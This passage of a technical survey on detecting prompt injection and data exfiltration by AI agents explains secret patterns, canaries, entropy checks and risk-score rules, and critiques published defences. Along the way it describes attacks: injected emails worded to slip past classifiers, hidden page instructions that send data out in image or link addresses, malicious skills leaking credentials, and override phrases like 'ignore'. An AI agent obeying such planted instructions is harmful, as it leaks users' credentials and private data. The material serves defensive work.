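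To use this pairing, a detector must identify familiar destinations and private values. It can treat a destination as familiar if the user named it or the operator approved it in advance, for example on an allow-list. An address that first appeared in a retrieved page should not count as familiar, because the attacker may have put it there. To identify private values, the software around the agent can keep a list of credentials it has supplied and text it has read from private files or emails. The detector then compares each outgoing field with the list.

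The detector also has to examine the parts of a web address separately, because a request to fetch a page can send data out in the address, usually as named values after a question mark. The detector should undo the standard encoding of web addresses before comparing these values with the list, since even a space or an "@" may appear as a numeric code.

### Secret formats and field names

Many services issue credentials in a recognisable format, so a detector can find them without knowing the exact value. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) publish a library of 22 patterns in *ClawGuard*, a security system for agents. ClawGuard checks tool calls before they run and the results that come back. It replaces each matching secret with a label that gives its type, such as one marking a redacted AWS key.

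| Group | What the patterns recognise |
|---|---|
| Cloud services | Keys for AWS, Google Cloud and Azure |
| Code hosting | GitHub and GitLab tokens |
| Messaging | Slack, Telegram and Discord tokens, and Slack webhook addresses |
| Login and payment | Signed login tokens, authorisation headers and Stripe keys |
| Cryptography | Blocks that contain private keys |
| Databases | Connection addresses that include a password |
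| Generic | Names such as "password" or "api key", followed by a value |

Some of these patterns are more specific than others. An AWS access key has a fixed four-letter prefix followed by 16 capital letters or digits, so ordinary text is unlikely to match by accident. An AWS secret key has no prefix, and the library describes it as a 40-character secret associated with an access key. Without that association, the description would also fit the checksum in the mock call. One of the Stripe patterns matches publishable keys, which businesses put in their web pages, so a match doesn't mean a secret has leaked.

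The generic patterns detect secrets by the name next to a value. The API key pattern requires at least 20 letters or digits after the name, which excludes `token_limit`. The password pattern accepts any unbroken string after an equals sign or colon, so it can match the sample passwords in a manual. It also misses a real password if the attacker tells the agent to put it in a field with a harmless-sounding name, such as "note".

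Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested a cruder keyword filter, which blocked any request whose web address contained a term such as "secret", "password" or "token", and so would block an address containing `token_limit`. No data got out in 30 runs with this filter, but the result is hard to interpret. The agent tried to send data in every run without a defence but in only 23.3% of runs with the filter, and a filter that checks requests after the model has written them should not change how often the model tries. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the data, but disguised data should have got past the filter, and none did.

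Pattern matching also fails when the secret is not in the call. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a web page contains an instruction to run a command that reads a private key from a file and sends it to an outside server. The command contains only the file's location, so the pattern library finds nothing to redact. ClawGuard still blocks the command, because the task does not allow the agent to run shell commands and a standing rule protects the folder that holds the key. A detector should therefore treat the location of a sensitive file as a warning sign, as well as the secret itself.

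Redacting credentials can also break legitimate tool calls. When a user asks for a script and supplies an API key, Zhao and colleagues replace the key with a label, and the user can put the key back later. In a login call, the same replacement would make the login fail, because the service would receive the label instead of the token. A detector therefore has to check where a credential is going before removing it.

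### Canaries

A canary is a made-up secret that no legitimate call should contain. The operator might plant one in a file of fake credentials or among the private data available to the agent. If it then appears in an outgoing call, that is strong evidence of a leak, and the detector does not need to test whether the string looks like a secret. A harmless task could still trigger the alarm if, for instance, the user asked the agent to copy the folder containing the canary to a backup service.

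In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leaked credentials when running malicious skills. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task. The team ran the skills in an isolated environment containing canaries, which are fake credentials with a unique marker, and counted the runs in which the marker leaked. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked it in one of 150 runs (0.7%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236 (5.1%). The comparison is rough because the two models did not receive the same set of skills.

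Claude identified the threat in its written response in 69.3% of runs but refused outright in only 11.3%. Counting refusals would therefore have been misleading, since many runs without a refusal did not leak the marker either. A canary is less informative in a live system. It reveals an attack that takes everything within reach, but an attacker who asks for one particular password may never touch it. Searching for the exact marker also misses encoded copies.

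### Character entropy

Some secrets have no known format, and an agent may encode private data in a way that hides it from a direct comparison. Detectors often look for such data by measuring character entropy, which is high when a string uses many different characters about equally often. In the formula below, each *p* is the share of the string taken up by one character:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

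The result is in bits per character. The string "aaaa" scores 0, "abab" scores 1 and "abcd" scores 2. The formula ignores the order of the characters, so "abcd" scores the same as "dbca".

The maximum entropy per character depends on how many different characters are available. Hexadecimal, which writes data with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, has 16 symbols, so its maximum is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Base64, another common way to write data as text, has 64 symbols and a maximum of 6 bits. The 26 English letters would reach 4.7 bits if they were equally common, but long passages average about 4.2 because letters like "e" are much more common than letters like "z".

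Length also limits a string's entropy, which cannot exceed log₂ *n* bits per character for a string of *n* characters. A 20-character string can therefore reach only 4.32, even if every character is different. The typical figures below assume random characters, except in the row for English.

| String | Maximum | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hexadecimal characters | 4.00 | 3.7 |
| 20 characters in the AWS access key format | 4.22 | 3.8 |
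| 20 base64 characters | 4.32 | 4.0 |
| Long English passage, letters only | 4.70 | 4.2 |
| 40 base64 characters | 5.32 | 4.8 |
| Very long base64 string | 6.00 | Nearly 6 |

No single threshold separates the secrets from the ordinary text. At 4.0, a detector would flag most long English passages but could never flag a hexadecimal string. At 4.5, it would not flag those passages and would catch most 40-character base64 strings, but no 20-character key could reach the threshold. At 3.5, it would catch most of the secrets but also flag a lot of ordinary text.

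The mock call has the same problem. Its checksum looks random but scores 3.74, while the title, "Update the library to version 4.2", scores 4.08 with spaces and punctuation included. A threshold of 4.0 would flag the title and miss the checksum.

Lan and colleagues tested an entropy filter that blocked values longer than 10 characters in web addresses if they scored above 4.0, on the grounds that typical API keys score between 4.5 and 5.5. But a value of 16 characters or fewer can score at most 4.0, so the filter never blocks one. A made-up key used as an example elsewhere in the paper has 20 characters and scores 3.85, so it would also get through.

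No data got out in the 30 runs with this filter, but the agent never tried to send any, so the test does not show whether the filter works. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values because of the monitoring, but nothing in their description of the filter indicates that the model knew about it.

It is better to identify the type of string first. A detector can then compare a hexadecimal or base64 string with others of the same encoding and length. It can also try to decode a long string and search the result for known secrets. SkillsMetric combines entropy with other measures, including how well the data compresses and whether neighbouring characters are related, and compares the results with those for harmless skills.

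These methods still raise false alarms for hashes and identifiers. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from some data, such as the checksum in the mock call. Software also uses long random identifiers for requests, sessions and documents, and a coding agent may handle dozens of them in an hour. No measure based on characters alone can distinguish a 40-character hexadecimal API key from a SHA-1 hash.

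High entropy is more useful as a reason to examine a value than as evidence that the value is secret. Other information can sometimes distinguish a harmless value from a secret. For example, the detector could recompute a checksum from the attached file, or confirm that a version identifier exists in the developer's repository. Exempting every field named "checksum" would be risky, because an attacker who tells the agent what to send can also choose the field names.

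### Leaks through links and images

Many chat applications let a model format its replies with Markdown, which writes an image as a short description followed by a web address. This allows the kind of leak that Microsoft described, in which loading an image sends out the data in its address. The leak works even if the image is blank or missing.

The output check therefore has to run before the application displays the reply. It should extract every address from images, links and HTML, and treat each one like an outgoing call. Image addresses need a stricter check than links because the request goes out before the user can notice anything suspicious. An application can also refuse to load images automatically from unfamiliar sites.

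EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker steal data without the user clicking anything. Damianakis and Psounis report that the attack arrived as an email whose instructions addressed the human recipient rather than Copilot. The email presented the instructions as routine steps and asked the reader not to mention the message, supposedly for compliance reasons.

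The attacker chose this wording to get past an injection classifier. A command's intended reader is usually a good clue, but the attacker had disguised it here. Damianakis and Psounis also found no structural spoofing in the email, so a search for fake role tags or tool results would have found nothing. An attack like this can pass every check on the incoming text, and the next chance to stop it is then the check on the outgoing address.

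An agent's visible reply can also fail to show what the agent has done. Lan and colleagues studied an agent that automatically previewed any web address in the conversation. They hid instructions in a page's title, description, body or link text, and the user asked only for a summary. In 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), the agent sent at least one request to the attacker's server. The final reply looked harmless in 95% of those runs.

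The 88.1% figure counts every run in which a request reached the attacker's server, even if the request contained nothing private. In half of the runs, the injected instructions were to send the data in one piece, and the first request contained private data in 96.7% of those runs. In the other half, the instructions were to split the data, so the first request was less likely to contain any of it.

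The test favoured the attacker. The researchers placed the secret directly in the model's context, gave the model almost no security instructions and tested only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The success rates are therefore a poor estimate for current commercial agents. The result about harmless replies applies more broadly, because any agent that can make web requests can leave them out of its reply.

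In 120 runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, which Lan and colleagues take as a sign that outbound traffic is a very reliable signal. But a clean page gave the agent no reason to contact that server, so these runs are weak evidence about false alarms in normal use, when an agent contacts many new sites for good reasons.

### Results from two complete systems

ClawGuard combines its pattern library with rules about the commands, files and websites that an agent may use. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model drafts rules for the user's task, and the user confirms them. Zhao and colleagues tested the whole system with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They mainly measured the share of attacks prevented, which GPT-5.4 judged from a full record of each run.

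Even without ClawGuard, the models prevented at least 92.78% of injections in web pages, documents and other ordinary content on each of the three benchmarks that test such attacks, so there was little room for improvement. With ClawGuard, they prevented all of them on two benchmarks and at least 99.08% on the third, InjecAgent.

In the other three benchmarks, the hidden instructions were in skills or in tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside services. These attacks succeeded more often, perhaps because an agent expects to find instructions in a skill or a tool's description. The table gives the average share of attacks prevented across the five models.

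| Benchmark | Where the attack was | No defence | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Skills | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox | Connected tools | 62.10% | 89.50% |
| MCPSecurityBench | Connected tools | 75.86% | 94.21% |

Zhao and colleagues did not test the pattern library separately, so these results do not show how many attacks it would stop by itself. In the worked example, the rules alone caught the attack. The benchmarks also include attacks not aimed at stealing data, such as deleting files or redirecting payments.

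A more relevant test used skills from a public collection that security scanners had labelled malicious or suspicious, 90 of which involved data exfiltration. On these, ClawGuard raised the share of attacks prevented from 41% to 67% for the weakest model and to 94% for the strongest. It uses the agent's own model to inspect skills and draft rules, which may explain why it protected weaker models less well.

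The system also reduced agents' performance on ordinary tasks. When it automatically refused every action that would normally need the user's approval, as it did in the security tests, agents kept 87.4% of their usual performance. They kept 95.1% when users could approve up to three actions per task, but the security tests did not include that setting.

SkillsMetric scans the files in a skill package without running them, so its results do not measure how well a detector would handle live tool calls. Chen and colleagues tested SkillsMetric on 2,000 skills from a public collection, which they treated as harmless, and 266 malicious skills they made themselves, mostly by inserting malicious content into real skills.

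It detected 26 of the 28 skills that exfiltrated data (92.9%) but only 13 of the 29 that contained encoded payloads (44.8%). Because the samples are small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 98% for exfiltration and 28% to 62% for encoded payloads. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

One part of SkillsMetric traces data through a skill's code to find paths that start with a credential, may encode it, and end with a network request. This check is similar to pairing a private value with a destination in a tool call, and the scanner gives it more weight than any other. The script can also show where the data came from, which a live detector often can't determine. A single tool call contains only the final value, so if the agent encoded that value first, the detector would need a record of earlier steps to identify it as a secret.

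Chen and colleagues also scanned the main instruction files of 138,133 public skills and flagged 2,414 of them (1.75%). They inspected the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a company's defences. These tools routinely handle credentials and make network requests, so they contain many of the same signals as an attack.

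## Combining the signals into one risk score

No single signal reliably separates attacks from harmless text and calls, so a detector needs a rule for combining several into one risk score. The choice of rule can determine whether the gate blocks a page or lets it through.

### The same signals under four rules

Suppose a retrieved page sets off three checks, each returning a value from 0 to 1. A pattern for override phrases returns 0.6, a classifier for commands addressed to a model returns 0.4, and a check for unfamiliar web addresses returns 0.2. The gate blocks any page that scores 0.70 or more.

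The simplest rule keeps the highest value, 0.60, so the page passes. Averaging the three values gives 0.40, so the page passes again. Averaging is flawed because extra evidence can lower the score. If the detector ran ten checks and the other seven returned zero, the average would be 0.12.

Another rule treats each value as an independent chance that the page is an attack:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

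Each bracket is the chance that one signal is a false alarm. In the example, the chance that all three are false alarms is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. The score is 1 − 0.192 = 0.808, so the gate blocks the page.

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, uses a rule that falls between the highest value and the independent chances. ResumeShield is an open-source defence against instructions that job applicants hide in their CVs to influence an AI screener. It sorts its findings by severity, starts with the strongest, and adds a shrinking amount for each of the others:

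*r*₁ = *w*₁

*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + ½ *w*ᵢ (1 − *r*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *w*ᵢ is the severity of finding *i*. Without the ½, the formula would combine the severities as if they were independent probabilities. The example page scores 0.60 with the first signal, 0.68 after adding the second and 0.712 after adding the third. ResumeShield labels a document suspicious from 0.30 and malicious from 0.70, so this page's score would be just high enough for the malicious label.

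Barach chose this formula to keep weak signals from adding up to a top risk score for a CV, because a false alarm can harm a real applicant. The formula slows this accumulation but does not prevent it. Eleven findings of 0.2 each would reach 0.72, whereas six would be enough to pass 0.70 if they were combined as independent probabilities.

ResumeShield caught 94.4% of the injected CVs in a set of 104 synthetic documents and flagged no clean ones. The score only helps an operator decide which CVs a person should check. Separate code removes hidden text and marks the rest as data before the model reads it. Without that marking, 16.7% of attacks still succeeded, compared with none when it was used. However, these tests used a simulated screener that looked for commands only outside the marked text, so their design guaranteed that no attack would succeed with marking.

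### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the signals' false-alarm probabilities is valid only if the signals are independent. In the example, the same phrase may trigger both the override pattern and the command classifier. The second signal then adds almost no evidence, and the detector should use only the higher of the two values.

| Rule | Three separate signals | First two counted once |
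|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strongest plus shrinking additions | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Independent chances | 0.81 | 0.68 |

With the overlap removed, no rule reaches 0.70. The two rules that blocked the page did so only because they counted one phrase twice.

The error can be much larger when signals are strong. In the earlier hypothetical word list, "ignore" was 60 times as common in injections as in ordinary inputs. If eight pages per million contain an injection, roughly the rate on Common Crawl, finding the word raises the chance of an injection to about 1 in 2,100. If the detector has two patterns that both match "ignore" and treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 60 twice and estimates the chance at about 1 in 36.

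Two signals from the same sentence can still be separate evidence. Barach's sample CV contains a sentence in white text with a font size of zero that tells the screener to disregard its instructions and give a top rating. The colour and font size overlap, since both show that someone hid the text. The override wording is separate evidence, because hidden text often contains no commands and many commands are visible.

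Several checks on an outgoing call can flag the same evidence. If the call contains a GitHub token in a field named "token", a format pattern, a field-name check and an entropy check may all flag that one string because it looks like a secret. None of them tests where the string is going, so an unfamiliar destination would be a second piece of evidence.

A developer can look for overlap by counting how often two signals occur together, separately for harmless items and for attacks. If one signal appears in 2% of harmless pages but in 90% of the harmless pages that have another signal, the two are far from independent. The detector can group such signals, take the highest value from each group, and combine the groups, which is how the example page gets 0.68. But if the developer groups signals that are independent, the detector discards evidence and may let an attack through.

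### Letting the highest severity win

Rules that keep only the most severe finding avoid double counting, because a duplicate cannot raise the maximum. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a system of this kind that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. It has 170 rules, each with a risk level from "none" to "critical" and a verdict: allow, warn, block or review. If several rules match, the system takes the most severe verdict and the highest risk level. It also compares that level with the results of its other checks:

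risk = max(rules, pattern analysis, sequence alerts, language model's opinion)

The system consults a language model only in unclear cases, and only if the operator has enabled that option. Sequence alerts cover signals spread over several actions, such as when an agent reads a sensitive file, encodes its contents and sends the result to an outside address. Each step may look minor, but the system detects the order and raises the risk to critical. Switching off sequence alerts did not change accuracy in Yang's tests, but each test scenario appears to have contained only one action, so the tests could not show whether the alerts help.

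If the combined risk score is the maximum of the individual scores, adding a check can raise it but never lower it. AgentTrust relies on this when it examines disguised commands. It decodes a command in several ways, checks every version and keeps the worst result, so a bad decoding cannot hide a danger found in another version.

If the risk score is the highest individual rating, several weak signals can't combine into a strong one. When a private value and an unfamiliar destination each count as medium risk, a call with both is still medium unless someone writes a rule for the pair. False alarms still accumulate, so ten independent checks that each flag 2% of harmless actions would together flag about 18% of them.

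In Yang's tests, adding a second check to the rules reduced missed attacks but increased false positives. He gave every action that the rules had not blocked to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, and kept the more severe of the two verdicts. On his main benchmark of 300 scenarios, the share of dangerous actions that would have run fell from 5.4% (seven of 129) to 0.8% (one). The share of harmless actions that the system did not allow outright rose from 2.3% (three of 133) to 9.0% (12). On a second set of 630 scenarios, missed attacks fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, while false positives rose from 2.1% to 4.8%.

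Yang labelled the main benchmark himself and added rules after the second set exposed gaps, so the absolute rates probably overstate performance, and the changes in them are more informative. He found that the language model often flagged routine commands, apparently because it lacked information about the project's policies. In a pilot, he used the model only when the rules had returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in missed attacks while adding about 30% as many false positives as using the model every time.

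### The same rule with different patterns

A published rule does not fully describe a detector, because its input signals may differ. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found this when auditing CASCADE, their own defence for systems that connect tools to models through that protocol.

CASCADE's rule engine searches a text with 93 patterns. It assigns an injection label (direct, indirect, hybrid or none) and a risk score from 0 to 100. It then applies this rule:

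flag if label ≠ none, or score > 50

Either condition is enough to flag a text, so a low-scoring text is still flagged if it has an injection label. The team tested both the engine alone and a full pipeline that combined rules with a comparison of meanings, and found that the pipeline contained a different rule module. Both modules followed the formula exactly, but on the same 5,000 texts they gave matching labels for only 2,720 and matching scores for only 1,293.

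The formula gives no way to predict how differently the separate engine and the pipeline's module performed. The engine flagged 2,216 texts, with a recall of 61.05% and a false positive rate of 6.05%. The module flagged 3,707, with a recall of 83.53% and a false positive rate of 52.66%.

The formatting of the test texts accounts for most of the false positives. The pipeline's module flagged all 747 harmless texts written in a fixed tool-call format, but only 54 of the 774 without it. A module like this would be nearly useless for checking outgoing calls, which are all formatted as tool calls.

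Later stages of the pipeline corrected many of these errors, but one stage introduced new ones. That stage, CASCADE's check for secrets in replies, looks for words such as "password" and "token". The test data contained no replies, so the pipeline ran the check on the first 100 characters of each input instead. A crude check can cause most of a pipeline's wrongful blocks if it can block a text on its own, and this one could deny a text that every other stage had allowed. It denied 27 texts, 23 of them harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

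Without its optional language-model review, the pipeline denied very few texts and referred 68.5% of them to a person. Its false positive rate was 11.70% if referrals count as positives and 1.51% if only denials do.

### Adding points for combinations

A weighted sum lets weaker signals accumulate and gives extra points to pairs that are more suspicious together. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, publish one called the Instruction Boundary Violation Score (IBVS). In general form:

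score = Σ *w x* + Σ *b c* − Σ *d y*

Each *x* is normally 1 if a signal is present and 0 if it is not, and *w* is the signal's weight. Similarly, each *c* marks a combination that adds a bonus *b*, and each *y* marks a reason for a deduction *d*. The table gives the weights and bonuses.

| Signal or combination | Points |
|---|---|
| Override: an attempt to cancel or replace earlier instructions or rules | 3.6 |
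| System spoofing: labels that imitate a system, developer, assistant or tool message | 3.1 |
| Evasion: encoding, disguised spelling or attempts to avoid a filter | 2.8 |
| Risky tool use, including exfiltration through a tool | 1.8 |
| A new role for the model | 1.2 |
| A harmful subject, such as malware or credential theft | 0.9 |
| Step-by-step wording, counted at most twice and only alongside stronger evidence | 0.4 |
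| Override with system spoofing | 2.4 |
| An override verb within 140 characters of a system or developer label | 2.6 |
| Harmful subject with evasion | 2.2 |
| Evasion with override, system spoofing or tool use | 2.0 |
| Tool use with system spoofing, plus override or evasion | 1.0 |
| Any of three especially specific combinations | 1.0 |
| Harmful subject with step-by-step wording, plus evasion or risky tool use | 8.0 |

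One of the paper's examples is a prompt that tells the model to drop its earlier instructions, encode a secret word and send the result. It earns 3.6 for the override, 2.8 for evasion and 2.0 because the two occur together:

3.6 + 2.8 + 2.0 = 8.4

IBVS also has a separate alarm for the clearest cases. One of its conditions is a score of at least 7.0 with two major signals, such as override and evasion. The example sets off the alarm only because of the combination bonus, without which it would score 6.4.

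The last bonus in the table, 8.0, may be a misprint. All the other bonuses are between 1.0 and 2.6, and 0.8 would fit the pattern much better. A text with a harmful subject, evasion and one step-by-step phrase would score 7.3 before this bonus, 15.3 with a bonus of 8.0, and 8.1 with a bonus of 0.8. None of the paper's worked examples contains this combination, so they don't show which value is correct. Akinrele and Gowda plan to release their code, and anyone reusing the weights could check the value there.

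Some of the bonuses also count the same evidence repeatedly. If a fake system label appears close to an override, the two signals add 6.7 points. Three bonuses for the pair then add 2.4, 2.6 and 1.0, for a total of 12.7. A similar score could avoid this by applying only the largest bonus for each pair.

### Deductions for text about attacks

IBVS subtracts points from text that seems to discuss attacks without attempting one. It subtracts 1.0 if the text discusses subjects such as system prompts, prompt injection or jailbreak detection, and 1.2 if there are signs of a harmless setting, such as research, homework or defensive work. It also subtracts 0.4 if the text is longer than 220 tokens, or 0.6 if it is longer than 320.

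For instance, a short course handout might explain what a "system:" label does. The label would add 3.1 points for spoofing, but both context deductions could apply and reduce the score to 0.9.

The context deductions do not apply if the text also contains an override, evasion or a harmful subject. Otherwise an attacker could lower the score by claiming that a request was for research. One of the paper's examples is a request for the steps of a phishing attack, worded as defensive research. It gets no deduction because phishing counts as a harmful subject. It still scores only 0.9, because step-by-step wording counts only alongside a strong enough signal, and the request contains none.

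This restriction makes the deductions useless for the tutorials that need them most. A tutorial that quotes an override phrase matches the override patterns, so it keeps the full 3.6 points. One that quotes the prompt from the worked example would score 8.4. Text of this kind made up much of what Khodayari and colleagues had to discard from their web search. The length deduction doesn't help much either, since it would apply to most web pages, harmless or not.

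The score also underrates the hidden paragraph in the developer's release notes. That paragraph contains a request for credentials, but no attempt to cancel earlier instructions, no imitation of a system message and no request for encoding. It might get 1.8 points for risky tool use and 0.9 for a harmful subject, far less than the tutorial. A polite statement that complete summaries always name the reader's project would probably get no points. IBVS measures attempts to take control of a model, and an attacker can request private data without openly trying to take control.

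### Matching patterns and meaning

A detector can catch some reworded attacks by comparing a text's meaning with that of known attacks. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines this comparison with pattern matching. The paper's system uses a language model to classify network traffic using stored records of earlier traffic, and an attacker might plant an injection in one of those records.

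An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system measures how close a retrieved record is to each of its known injections and keeps the highest similarity:

*s* = 0.5 × pattern match + 0.5 × highest similarity

The pattern match is 1 or 0. A record that matches a pattern and has a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.9. If an attacker rewords it so that no pattern matches but the similarity stays at 0.8, the score falls to 0.4.

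Without a pattern match, the score cannot exceed 0.5. A gate with a cut-off of 0.70 would therefore miss every attack that avoided the patterns, however close its meaning was to a known injection. The two halves of the score also overlap, because a stock phrase is likely to both match a pattern and resemble a stored example.

Apurba and colleagues add this score to two other penalties, multiply the total by 0.3 and subtract the result from the record's search ranking score, instead of applying a cut-off. This score alone would lower the record scoring 0.9 by 0.27 and the reworded one by 0.12. Subtracting a penalty suits similarity scores better than a fixed cut-off because some embedding models give even unrelated texts a fairly high similarity. If every record loses about the same amount, the order stays the same.

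The team found that lowering suspicious records in the ranking worked better than removing them, but their results provide little evidence about the half-and-half formula itself. Most of the protection came from another penalty, which checks whether a record's label fits its content. Injections changed the classification in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when the model read several records, compared with 35% to 55% when it read one, so much of the resistance came from the extra records.

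### Learning the weights from examples

A developer can also let a program choose the weights. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum, *z*, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

During training, the program adjusts the weights so that labelled attacks get high scores and harmless examples get low ones.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, use this method to keep injected pages out of the search results that a language model reads. Their score has three signals: the page's relevance to the query (*r*), signs of search manipulation such as repeated keywords (*a*), and the likelihood that the page contains an instruction (*i*). It also has two interaction terms, which multiply relevance by each of the other signals:

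*z* = *b* + β₁*r* + β₂*a* + β₃*i* + β₄*ar* + β₅*ir*

The interaction terms let a signal's weight depend on the page's relevance. For example, if β₃ were 2 and β₅ were 3, the instruction signal would have a weight of 2.3 at a relevance of 0.1 and 4.7 at a relevance of 0.9.

The system removes pages that score above 0.973853. The team does not claim that the scores work as probabilities, so this cut-off does not necessarily mean a probability of 97%. They chose it to remove at most 0.5% of clean pages in a calibration set, and it removed between 0.59% and 0.65% of clean pages in the test.

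With a standard keyword search, the combined score cut the share of cases in which the injected page reached the model from 94.1% to 15.8%. Averaged over three search methods, it let through 14.9% of injected pages and barely affected the ranking of clean pages. The instruction signal alone let through 41.7%, while the manipulation signal alone let through 14.4% but greatly reduced ranking quality. These results support combining the signals, although the team did not set the three versions to the same false positive rate.

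The value of the interactions is still unknown because Zhou and colleagues did not test a matching model without them. The test also used the same four ways of building an injected page as the training data, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Some requests phrased as questions about sentiment reached the model much more often than average, and half of them did so under one search method. In a follow-up with two small models, the team could not confirm that either had followed any of the injections, even without the defence, so the results show which pages reach a model but not how many attacks succeed.

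An interaction can also represent a private value paired with an unfamiliar destination. The table compares two sets of made-up weights, both with *b* = −5. The first gives each signal 4 points, while the second gives each signal 2 points and adds 4 if both are present.

| Outgoing call | Separate weights only | With an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Private value, familiar destination | 0.27 | 0.05 |
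| Harmless value, unfamiliar destination | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Private value, unfamiliar destination | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Private value, familiar destination, and another signal worth 2 points | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Both versions catch the likely leak. The last row could be an ordinary login in which the token also sets off an entropy check. At a cut-off of 0.70, the version without an interaction term would block it.

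### Hand-set and learned weights

Setting weights by hand requires no labelled attacks, which helps with exfiltration because examples are rare. It does require a varied set of harmless texts for testing and someone who understands the attacks. The weights can look more precise than they are. An expert who gives an override 3.6 points and system spoofing 3.1 is judging the override to be somewhat more serious, and another expert might reasonably reverse them.

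Hand-set scores often fail because whoever set them overlooked an overlap between signals, as with the stacked bonuses in IBVS. They also don't adapt to new attack methods until someone revises them.

Learning the weights requires many labelled attacks and harmless items similar to those the agent will handle, including enough examples of each important combination of signals. For instance, five examples of a private value sent to an unfamiliar destination are too few to reliably estimate the weight of that combination.

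Regression handles overlapping signals better than simple addition. If two signals always occur together in the training data, regression gives the pair about as much weight as it would give one signal alone. However, it has no good basis for dividing that weight between them. If each signal gets half, an attacker who avoids one also removes half the weight.

Learned weights can also reflect accidents in the training data. In the corpus that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited, 65.6% of the texts used one of five fixed formats, and the format alone showed whether each of those texts was labeled malicious or harmless. A model trained on that corpus could classify all of those texts correctly without learning anything about attacks. Hand-set weights would not pick up this pattern automatically, though whoever sets them might still tune them to the same corpus.

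The two methods can work together. Akinrele and Gowda fed the IBVS signals into logistic regression and other models, with modest gains. In this approach, people define the signals and the models learn from data how much each one counts.

A maximum is the easiest score to explain, since the detector only has to name the rule that produced it. For a hand-set sum, the detector can list the points, as in the calculation of 8.4. For logistic regression, it can list each weight multiplied by its signal, but interactions and overlapping signals make the individual weights harder to interpret. In SearchInject, the instruction signal is itself the output of a model trained on words and short strings of characters, so a full explanation would also have to cover how that model produced its output. When a language model gives the verdict, it can write a plausible reason, but that reason may not describe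 how it reached the decision.

Explaining a decision also requires a record of the score that determined it. CASCADE's pipeline calculated a combined score but logged only one of its components, and it did not log the cut-offs in force. It recorded 1,552 texts as scoring below the cut-off for review, which the audit identified as 0.36, yet the logged component was 0.36 or higher for 1,030 of them. The block cut-off also changed after about the first 50 requests, so the pipeline denied 12 malicious texts early in the run but sent identical copies to a person later. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had to inspect the code to explain these inconsistencies. A detector should therefore record the signal values, the version of the weights, the final score and the cut-off for every decision.

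## Setting the threshold and choosing what the gate does

To use a risk score, someone must decide how high it has to be to trigger the gate and what the gate then does. Both choices depend on how rare attacks are, because when attacks are rare, even a false positive rate that looks small in a test can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 passages and 10 of them are malicious. A detector with 90% recall flags nine of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless passages, and a reviewer opens about 112 alarms for each attack found. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 100 harmless passages, and the reviewer opens about 12 alarms for each attack found.

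Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If *π* is the share of items that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Precision is 0.9% in the first case and 8.3% in the second. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only nine of the 99,990 harmless passages, a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The detector with the 1% false positive rate classifies 99.0% of the passages correctly, while one that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

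Tests often contain a far higher share of attacks than an agent would encounter, which makes precision look better. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, tested a version of DeBERTa, a small language model that developers often train to classify text. The model's precision was 89.3% when one item in 10 was an injection. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 7.0% if one item in 1,000 were an injection.

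Precision also depends on what kinds of harmless items the agent reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that the mix of harmless items mattered as much as the attack rate. For instance, a detector that wrongly flags mostly manuals raises far more false alarms for an agent that reads little else.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A developer who can tolerate a false positive rate of 0.1% needs to know the recall at that rate, which AUROC doesn't give. AUROC equals the recall averaged over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. A detector could have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch no attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, if it caught none at rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates.

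Real detectors show a milder version of this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor that combines an agent's visible behaviour with measurements from inside the model. On one dataset, its AUROC was 0.957, but with a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5%, it caught only 64% of the cases it should have flagged, short of the required 80%. Using more data to set the threshold did not fix this, which suggests that the scores of cases that should and should not be flagged overlapped too much.

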